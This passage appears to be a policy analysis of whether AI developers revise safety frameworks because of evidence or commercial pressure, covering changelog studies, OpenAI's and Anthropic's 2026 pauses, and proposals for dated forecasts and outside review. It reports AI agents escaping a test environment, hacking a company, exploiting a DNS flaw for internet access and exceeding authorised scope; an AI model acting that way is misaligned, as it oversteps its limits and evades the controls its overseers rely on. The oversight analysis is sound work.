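Readers would miss 70% of the weakenings (130 of 187) but only 52% of the strengthenings (28 of 54), and this is the finding that seems to bear on motive. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. In version 2.0, for example, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause scaling if it couldn't follow its own safety procedures into a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account, although pausing remained among the steps in version 2.2.

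Zhu compares two explanations from the study of organisations. One comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, no department sees everything that has changed, so the people who write the change log describe the changes they intended and miss many others. These blind spots would leave many changes out of the log, but there is no particular reason they would leave out weakenings more often. The other is that organisations keep up a display for outsiders that differs from what they do, which would make unfavourable changes less visible. Zhu thinks display fits the difference between 70% and 52% better than blind spots do.

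Even so, Zhu declines to infer intent, and points out that the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added. Someone who spent six months designing a new kind of risk report is likely to describe it in detail, and may have little to say about the sentence it replaced. This would produce the same difference even if no one wanted to hide the loosening.

The difference also almost disappears under the lenient standard, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unidentified (p = 0.74). Companies mentioned the relevant class of commitments about equally often in both cases, but were vaguer about weakenings. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updated its framework, without saying that the required discussions had become less frequent. Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities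 in the same revision that removed the number from its AI research threshold.

The coders also agreed least on whether an announcement was full or partial. On this part of the task, the two additional Claude models scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Methodologists usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The result for the strict standard (p = 0.022) was also calculated as if changes within one revision were independent, so it overstates the certainty. In the result's favour, the difference remained after re-examination, though it was smaller than the 75% against 50% found in an earlier round of coding.

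If the difference is real and some companies do prefer to keep quiet about loosening their commitments, that would be evidence of how they want to appear, but not of why they loosened them. A company might be vague about removing a safeguard it had found useless because it expected critics to assume the worst, while one that had given in to competition might say so openly. Some of the most consequential weakenings were among the most clearly announced. Meta recorded in its change log that its response to a model at the "high" risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI listed its clause about rivals as one of the twelve items in its log.

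## Events that change only the evidence or only the stakes

Zhu's count shows which way companies tend to revise their frameworks but not why, because most of the events behind the revisions changed both the evidence and the commercial stakes. Outsiders can instead look for a separating event, which changes either what a developer knows about risk or its commercial stakes, but not both. Sargent used a change of monetary policy in a similar way.

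Suppose a university publishes a trial showing that filters on questions about pathogens stop far fewer people than developers had assumed. For a developer that has no launch planned and is not raising money, e in the model of the $60 million safeguard has fallen and c has stayed the same. The developer should now revise its policy if it follows the evidence, but has no new reason to if it follows only its commercial interest.

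A share sale, by contrast, changes only the stakes. The developer now has owners who expect growth, but it knows no more about pathogens than it did the week before, so learning gives it no reason to revise its safety policy.

Real events rarely change only the evidence or only the stakes. A published trial may also worry customers, and a share sale also makes lawyers reread the safety policy. An event is still useful if it changes one far more than the other.

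### Five patterns and what they predict

| Pattern | If learning drives revisions | If commercial pressure drives revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Revision after new evidence, with no release pending | Likely, in whichever direction the evidence points | Unlikely, since the company can wait until the commitment becomes expensive |
| Revision after a funding round or listing that taught nothing about risk | No more likely than at any other time | More likely, in the direction investors reward |
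| How far a loosening extends | Only to the risk the evidence concerns | To whatever is costly, including risks the evidence doesn't touch |
| Reversal once the pressure eases | Unlikely without new evidence | More likely |
| Revision that costs the company money | Likely if the evidence shows more danger | Unlikely, unless the company expects to gain more elsewhere |

The scope of a loosening is probably the most useful of these signs, because outsiders can check it in the published text. A developer that loosens its policy because of new evidence about its pathogen filter should relax only the filter. If it also relaxes its protection against theft, the evidence can't explain that change. But some evidence applies to nearly the whole policy, such as the slow progress of regulation, which Anthropic cited as a reason for version 3.0 of its policy.

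A company that loosens its policy on only one risk may still be engaging in motivated reasoning, because it may have studied only the safeguard that was delaying its launch.

A revision made when no model release is pending is about as informative, if outsiders can find one. The leading developers now release models so often that they nearly always have one pending, and they don't announce every launch in advance. They also decide when to commission a study and when to publish it.

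Funding rounds and stock market listings have public dates, but the company knows about them long before anyone else. It may revise its safety policy months ahead to attract investors, so someone who checks only the months afterwards will miss the revision.

Reversals are weak evidence of why a company loosened a policy, but better evidence of why it tightened one. Hardly anyone inside a company asks to bring back a burdensome safeguard, so one removed purely for financial reasons may stay gone long after those reasons stop mattering. A safeguard added to placate a regulator can be expected to weaken once the regulator loses interest, while one added because of evidence should remain until the evidence changes. Outsiders may have to wait years to see which happens.

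### Anti-smoking laws in 675 cities

Political scientists have used distinct predictions like these to separate learning from rival explanations. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest cities in the United States from 1975 to 2000. The laws covered smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside their packets. For each year a city still had no such law, they estimated how likely it was to pass one, given its own characteristics and what other governments had done.

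They derived a different prediction from each mechanism:

- **Learning:** a city becomes more likely to act as more of its state's population comes under similar local laws, because it has more experience to draw on.
- **Competition:** a city hesitates if the law would send business to its neighbours, for example if smokers could easily eat in the next town instead.
- **Imitation:** a city follows the nearest larger city, whatever the law achieved there. The effect should fade quickly, since a city that wants to resemble its neighbour has little reason to wait.

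They also tested for coercion, because state governments can restrict what cities may pass.

Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms. Imitation was the shortest-lived, as they had predicted. Larger cities were better able to learn from others and less susceptible to competition from their neighbours.

The evidence for learning is the least direct. Shipan and Volden measured how widely cities had adopted a law, not how well it worked. A law can spread through a state because it succeeds, or because voters across the state change their minds at about the same time. The formal model that Volden published with Ting and Carpenter in the same year is a reason to be cautious about inferring learning from a law's spread.

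Their choice of laws also suggests a way to check whether cities hesitate because they fear losing business. Restaurants can lose smokers to the next town, but government buildings have no customers to lose, so this fear should hold back restaurant laws much more than laws about government buildings. If a city hesitated equally over both, something else would have to explain it.

The same statistical analysis wouldn't work for AI companies. The cities provide up to 17,550 observations (675 cities over 26 years), before excluding years in which a city already had the law. Twelve companies over three years would provide only 36, and those observations would be far from independent, since the companies face the same rivals and read the same news.

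The same check works for AI companies. A filter that annoys customers is like a restaurant law, because those customers can leave for a more lenient rival. Rules for isolating a company's own test environments are closer to the law for town halls, because customers never notice them. If a company relaxes both after a rival's launch, the launch can explain only the change to the filter, and a general wish to move faster becomes a more plausible explanation.

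City size also has a counterpart, which is a company's competitive strength. A company with a long lead or large cash reserves can more easily keep a costly safeguard when a rival drops it. If strong and weak companies respond to the same evidence in the same way, that supports learning, and if only the weaker ones loosen their policies, that supports pressure. A dozen companies are too few for a statistical test, but an observer can still use this difference to choose which companies to compare.

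### OpenAI's pauses and its unfinished framework

OpenAI tightened its practices several times between July and November 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident changed both the evidence and the stakes, because OpenAI learned that its test environment was too weakly isolated and another breach became much more dangerous for the company.

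The next piece of evidence was somewhat cleaner. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before, from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so this was new information about a different model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's agentic uses, including in training.

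We would expect this order from learning, with test results first and restrictions on the model concerned within days. The results also made Astra more valuable, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep going. But the 2025 framework already required safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, so OpenAI was mainly keeping a commitment. And after the events of July, it had good commercial reasons to be careful with any model skilled at hacking.

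OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause with its framework rewrite on 18 August. The pause applied to deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Axios reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said staff would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met. An open-ended halt is a bigger risk to a company's schedule than a fixed one.

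A second halt followed in September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a faulty DNS setting to gain limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

If OpenAI paused before anyone outside the company knew of the problem, the pause would be almost purely a response to evidence. However, the Associated Press reported in September that the pause came hours after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. The company may have been responding to what its model had done on the 20th, to the reaction it expected to the disclosure, or to both. An outsider would interpret the pause differently if the timing of these events shifted by a few days.

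OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says more generally that the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

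The November account describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI tests the system by having its strongest models try to break out of it. The company says these requirements slow its releases. It is less definite about who checks the results, saying only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them.

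As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework, and the April 2025 version still seems to be current. OpenAI's 29 October update was to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The September guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, were only a step towards new rules, and in them OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration.

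The delay fits both explanations, since a company that is still learning should not settle its rules too early, and a company that wants flexibility has no reason to hurry. For now, OpenAI's stricter practices are described mostly in posts. It could drop one without editing its framework, which would make the reversal harder for outsiders to notice.

#### What else favoured tightening

California's lawsuit in November was one of several pressures pushing OpenAI in the same direction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI already knew about its own incidents, so the lawsuit changed its stakes far more than its evidence. The lawsuit came too late to explain the pauses of August and September,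 unless OpenAI was expecting it. It could help explain why OpenAI published a long account of its safety reviews in November, but most of the practices the account described were older.

OpenAI has also cited harm to its competitive position in arguing for rules that would bind its rivals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 November that pausing had hurt it competitively and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards that would keep more careful companies from being at a disadvantage. Someone with no stake in OpenAI might well support that, but so might a company that had already taken the precautions and wanted its competitors to bear the same burden.

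Observers drew opposite conclusions from OpenAI's decision to bring in outside assessors. On 16 November, the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its safety work from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. ITPro thought political pressure had, because OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, an agreement in which leading AI companies promised to police themselves. A company can make such a promise voluntarily and still find it hard to refuse a president.

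The terms were also narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

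OpenAI made a broad promise during a scandal and narrowed it two months later, which partly fits the reversal pattern, although California's lawsuit meant the pressure had hardly eased. OpenAI may have learned that open access is hard to reconcile with confidentiality. But it must have known about its own secrets in September, so the narrowing is mild evidence that publicity partly motivated the original promise. It is much weaker evidence about the technical safeguards, which OpenAI had not withdrawn.

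#### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, divided by subject, and that the company described this as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture.

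OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, conceded it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two sides largely agree on who does the work but disagree about whether those people are still a team. If OpenAI reorganised them to look leaner to investors, this would be the change that best fits commercial pressure, since nothing about the break-in suggests that coordination mattered less. But specialists who work alongside the researchers may notice dangers sooner, and a shared manager can still combine their findings. The reorganisation should be judged by whether the assessments became better or worse, and neither account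 shows which.

A company that wanted only to ship as fast as possible would be unlikely to accept the lost training time and delayed product that OpenAI did, but one that feared another public breach could well have accepted them. OpenAI also matched its changes closely to the evidence, strengthening isolation and monitoring after models had escaped. This would normally favour learning, but a company that cared only about avoiding another scandal would strengthen the same safeguards. Stricter safeguards in an area the scandal hadn't touched, such as biology, would have been more informative.

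### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq 11 days before publication.

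*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". (Alignment means that a model acts as people intend.) He added that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay.

Amodei presumably meant that statement to show good faith, but it weakens both explanations. If it is true, Anthropic was responding to neither a sudden scandal nor a sudden discovery. The learning explanation then requires a more gradual source of evidence, and faster AI progress is one. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability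 to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR published this estimate in November, but Anthropic already had the underlying data.

The statement is also hard to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken.

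#### Did the listing cause it?

A stock-market listing may not separate learning from commercial pressure, even though selling shares gives a company no new evidence about the danger of its models. On the simplest account of pressure, Anthropic would have loosened its policy to please its new shareholders, but it tightened the policy instead. However, investors may also reward visible caution, so pressure could also lead to an announcement like the one on 30 November.

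The dates make a direct link to the first day of trading unlikely. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the commentator's blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors. Anthropic therefore made the decision at least three and a half weeks before the listing and five weeks before the essay.

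That doesn't rule out the listing as a cause, since a company that files a prospectus in October has usually been preparing for some time. The earlier disclosure is more useful as evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But outsiders still can't check the original schedule or see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed.

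#### What Anthropic could gain

In the essay, Amodei explains how such a measure can help the company that adopts it. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice, and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top. It may well make the industry safer, but it works because responsible practices benefit the companies that adopt them.

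Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and Nolan reports that a coalition had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety and could lose staff over this, so it had a commercial reason to do something visible.

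The possible regulatory gain is larger and harder to estimate. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Just before that, Amodei was offering lawmakers a detailed proposal. He suggested that every frontier developer should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A company that had already adapted to such a rule would find it easier to follow than its rivals.

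In September, Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that favour the company. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wants federal law to set mainly a minimum, with the states free to go further in most areas. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a company that wanted light and predictable rules would normally prefer a federal law that overrides the states.

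This kind of suspicion predates the listing. When Anthropic discussed a possible pause in June, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called its post more strategic marketing than a concrete attempt to restrain developers. That claim is about motive, though, and a plan can be both good marketing and good safety policy.

Anthropic's share price may not show whether investors saw the delay as a cost. The shares rose about 7% at the opening on 30 November, and WPXI reports that they closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The previous week, they had fallen below their initial offering price of $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

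But the rise is poor evidence that the delay pleased investors. Tech Trenches notes that a major provider of stock indexes added Anthropic at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. The rumours about encryption could also have attracted buyers. Because the prospectus had disclosed the delay in October, the share price should already have reflected most of its effect. The rise shows only that any alarm about the delay did not outweigh the other influences on the price.

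#### Which of the measures cost most

The six-week delay probably did set Anthropic back. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would erase about half of a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the launch delays as costly.

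Two other facts reduce the cost. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing, so most of the products that would bring in money over the next few months were already out.

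The 14-day wait is even weaker evidence. It is 16–23% as long as the wait Amodei proposed for the law, and it doesn't apply to research that Anthropic classifies as safety or security work. The rule may be a sensible experiment, but a company could adopt one like it mainly to make its legislative proposal more credible, while giving up little.

The transfer of staff seems more informative, because where a company assigns its people can reveal its goals. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on safety and security indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Anthropic also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during the delay. It found them too late for them to have caused the decision, and many may be trivial, but if a good share were serious, the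 decision was based on a real weakness.

Fear of breaking the old promise can't explain the six-week pause, because Anthropic had abandoned that promise nine months earlier. This is true whether or not six weeks counts as the extended pause that thezvi was waiting for.

### Why a costly revision is evidence but not proof

When a company acts against its commercial interest, outsiders have good reason to look for another motive. Motivated reasoning also tends to favor conclusions that cost the company little money, so a conclusion that costs it a lot is less likely to be the result of motivated reasoning. But outsiders often see what a revision costs the company without seeing what the company gains.

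Suppose a delay costs a company $2 billion in lost sales. The company expects that announcing the delay will lower the chance of a hostile law by five percentage points, and the law would cost it $50 billion. The expected savings are $2.5 billion, so the delay is profitable even if the company thinks its models are harmless.

The same step is therefore stronger evidence in some circumstances than in others. In a quiet year, an observer might give a costly tightening a probability of 0.3 if learning drives revisions and 0.1 if pressure does. If the observer starts at even odds, seeing such a step raises the probability of learning to 75%. After a scandal, with a lawsuit, a stock market listing and a new Congress ahead, tightening is more likely under either explanation. If the probabilities are now 0.6 and 0.5, the same step raises the probability of learning to only about 55%. These figures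 are guesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic both took their measures in circumstances much closer to the second case.

A company can recover the cost of a precaution through its reputation only if other people hear about it, and even holding back a model can advertise how powerful the model is. Costly precautions that a company doesn't announce are better evidence, though outsiders seldom learn of them at the time. It is easier to find costly precautions that continue after the news coverage stops. If Anthropic's former model builders are still working on security in a year, that will be better evidence of its reasons than the six weeks were.

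## Records that would let outsiders tell the difference

Outsiders will have to wait to see whether Anthropic's former model builders stay in security work. Companies could shorten the wait somewhat by keeping better records, especially records made before a revision. A company that explains a revision afterwards already knows what the change saves or costs, and it can pick whichever reasons fit. It has less room to do that if it wrote down in advance what it expected and what would change its mind.

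In the model of the $60 million safeguard, the evidence was consistent with any value of e between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer chose 0.4 after its costs had risen. If it had published its estimate of 0.5 a year earlier, and described a trial and how low the result would have to be for it to lower that estimate, outsiders still couldn't have observed its motives, but they could have checked whether it ran the trial and got a result that low.

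The bargaining students who wrote down their estimates before learning their roles were in a similar position. A company is never fully in that position, because it always knows that fewer restrictions are cheaper. But it often doesn't know which of its safeguards will be delaying a launch in two years, or how much the delay will cost. A forecast is therefore better evidence the earlier it is recorded, and one made the week before a launch is worth little more than an explanation given just afterward.

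### What registration did for clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% cutoff, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success. Preregistration prevents this by having them name the main outcome in a public registry before they have any results.

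*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their trials in advance, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome, which the researchers might once have presented as the main one.

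Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and did not run an experiment, so registration may not explain the whole fall. Ordinary care had also improved, for example, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment has a benefit. But they found that neither industry sponsorship nor a change in the use of placebos explained the fall.

Trial researchers also use a registry that somebody else runs, whereas an AI company usually keeps the official copy of its own framework. Zhu found nine files that companies had changed without a new identifier, keeping the same web address or version label. An advance record is of little use if its author can edit it later, so someone outside the company has to hold a dated copy.

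### Conditions stated in advance

A company can say beforehand which events would lead it to loosen or tighten a commitment. OpenAI's clause about rivals is one such condition. Anthropic has three in version 3.4 of its policy, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
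- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Outsiders learn most from these conditions when a company departs from them, either by loosening a rule when no condition applies or by doing nothing when one does. Anthropic may already be close to such a test. Under its July definition, a model crosses the threshold if, among other things, AI progress has doubled in speed, automation has plausibly contributed a substantial part of that, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's November estimate for Anthropic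 was also about a doubling, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

Since Anthropic wrote the definition four months before METR published its estimate, outsiders can compare the two. But METR's range includes values above and below 2, so even a numerical condition leaves room for judgement. Anthropic had also changed the definition in April and July. The July version excludes a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because METR found that the overall pace had risen.

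A company could game a stated condition by changing its definitions as the event the condition describes approaches. It could also use terms such as "clear evidence" and "significant lead" and be the only judge of whether they apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its conditions are high-level and that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. A company could also state conditions for loosening its policy and none for tightening it. All of this would be harder if the company named an outside judge and agreed to apply new definitions only to models it had not yet begun to train.

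### Dated forecasts

Companies often say they revised a policy because a safeguard turned out to be too burdensome. Forecasts of test results and safeguard costs would help outsiders check this claim. A cost far above the forecast would show that the company had learned something, but if the cost was close to the forecast, the revision would need another explanation. Anthropic's staffing forecast for ASL-3 security is a rare case where outsiders could make this comparison.

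Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and changed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, records how confident the company was about each goal when it set it. In February the company was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on data retention by 1 April, and it did so on 29 March. It had only "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build a system that found jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme did. It reported success in October, when the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons.

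These forecasts are useful, but nobody can score them properly because "moderate" could mean a probability of 50% or 75%. If Anthropic used numbers, readers could check over the years whether about seven in ten of its 70% forecasts came true.

A company could game its forecasts by inflating the expected cost of a safeguard. If the safeguard then turned out cheaper, the company would look efficient, and if the cost came close to the forecast, the company could call the safeguard unaffordable. A parallel forecast by an outside expert would make an inflated forecast easier to spot. The company could also make many forecasts and mention only those that suited it. Publishing every forecast with its result would prevent this.

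### A log that ties changes to evidence

Zhu found that readers of the companies' own accounts would miss most changes, and proposes that developers be required to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of that change. This list would show outsiders what had changed but not why. To help them judge the reasons, a company would also have to record the evidence behind each change, when it obtained that evidence, when someone first proposed the change, and any launch that the old commitment was delaying.

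For Anthropic's May 2025 footnote, such a log would show whether the company reached its conclusion about insiders before or after it knew it would soon have to apply ASL-3. The date of the first proposal matters because, as with version 3.0, evidence that arrived later can't have started the process.

A company could game this log by studying only the safeguards that delay launches, so the log should also include studies that led to no change. Outsiders also can't check the log if the company withdraws the old texts. Zhu reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its document for legal purposes, contains an itemised log covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones from the portal where it published them.

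### What the law requires

California's SB-53 already requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, the law doesn't define a material modification. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

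A company can meet these duties without helping anyone tell learning from commercial pressure. The developer of the $60 million safeguard could write that the safeguard was no longer worth its cost, which was true of every safeguard it deleted. It would then have given a justification under the Californian law and told the AI Office how and why the framework had changed. As Zhu describes them, neither set of rules requires a company to give the evidence, its date or the commercial circumstances.

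Nor would the duty do much to expose motivated reasoning, which already produces a justification that seems reasonable.

The legal duty to justify changes may not apply to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the document that matters most. Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance, and the duty may cover a change to the policy only if it also changes that framework. Anthropic does promise in the policy to log the differences between versions.

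### Anthropic's roadmap log

Anthropic comes closest to keeping a log of reasons in its roadmap. Anthropic (2026) lists twelve dated updates between 2 April and 19 October 2026, one of which only corrects a mistyped date. The archive preserves the earlier wording, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it later reported.

On 2 April, Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for Phase 1 of a security project. The project was to find out, on a very small scale, what the company's work would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. Phase 1 was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the Phase 1 deadline to 30 September.

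The company gave two reasons. It wanted to use the resources for another goal, a long list of ordinary security improvements, because it thought these would do more for safety over the next few months. Initial discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

Some of this suggests that Anthropic changed its plan because of something it had learned. It said it was moving the resources to other security work, which someone with no stake in the company might well have recommended, and it kept the goal instead of deleting it. But Anthropic had warned in April that it might give the project lower priority "depending on what we determine in Phase 1", and it did so before finishing Phase 1. It cited discussions as evidence but gave no date or findings, so a team that was simply going to miss its deadline could have written the same entry.

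The October update helps a little. Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed down work, but it had not focused on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work". It also planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. This doesn't contradict its scepticism in May, since isolating the systems that run finished models is easier than isolating a whole company. But no update shows how much the transfer sped up the ordinary improvements, and that speedup was the main reason for the delay. Outsiders would need that figure, and the number of people who moved, to judge whether the faster improvements were worth the delay.

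Another entry contains better evidence. Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data against the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. In October it reported that these checks had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it had stopped running them routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing. This is a plausible case of learning that a safeguard is redundant, but outsiders can't see how large the samples were or whether the check would have caught a planted problem. Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after its deadline and conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

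GovAI's analysts point out that Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges its own progress. Anthropic doesn't say in any of the twelve entries whether the old goal was delaying a product. The log covers the roadmap, so changes to the policy appear only in the policy's changelog, where Anthropic often gives a reason but seldom a finding with a date.

### Review by an outsider

A reviewer inside the company could read what a public log leaves out. With access to the test results and the launch calendar, the reviewer could check whether a study of a safeguard began before or after the safeguard started to delay a release. The reviewer could also read rejected drafts and talk to staff who had opposed the change. This evidence wouldn't prove what the company would have done without commercial pressure, but it would rule out many possible explanations.

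Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, and neither clearly covers revisions of the policy. The first is a review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments on its reasoning and redactions within 30 days. The review is required only in narrow cases, though since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one. A Risk Report has to discuss missed roadmap goals, changes to the roadmap and changes in how Anthropic reduces risk, but it doesn't have to discuss changes to the policy text. A reviewer might therefore examine the delayed security project without considering the new definition of a threshold.

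The other is a roughly annual check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. By design, it doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the board had approved a revision but wouldn't consider whether the evidence supported it.

Reviewers sometimes contradict the company publicly. METR (2026) examined the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

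#### What METR agreed to in October

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted text.

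CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management as the subjects of the assessment. Policy revisions could fall under risk management, but neither news report mentions them. A revision would also be hard to assess because legally privileged information is off limits, so METR probably couldn't read a lawyer's advice on rewording a commitment. METR also might not see sales forecasts or fundraising plans, which would leave it with much of the evidence about risk but little about Anthropic's commercial stakes. Anthropic could close most of this gap by showing METR each proposed revision, together with the launch calendar, before the board votes on it.

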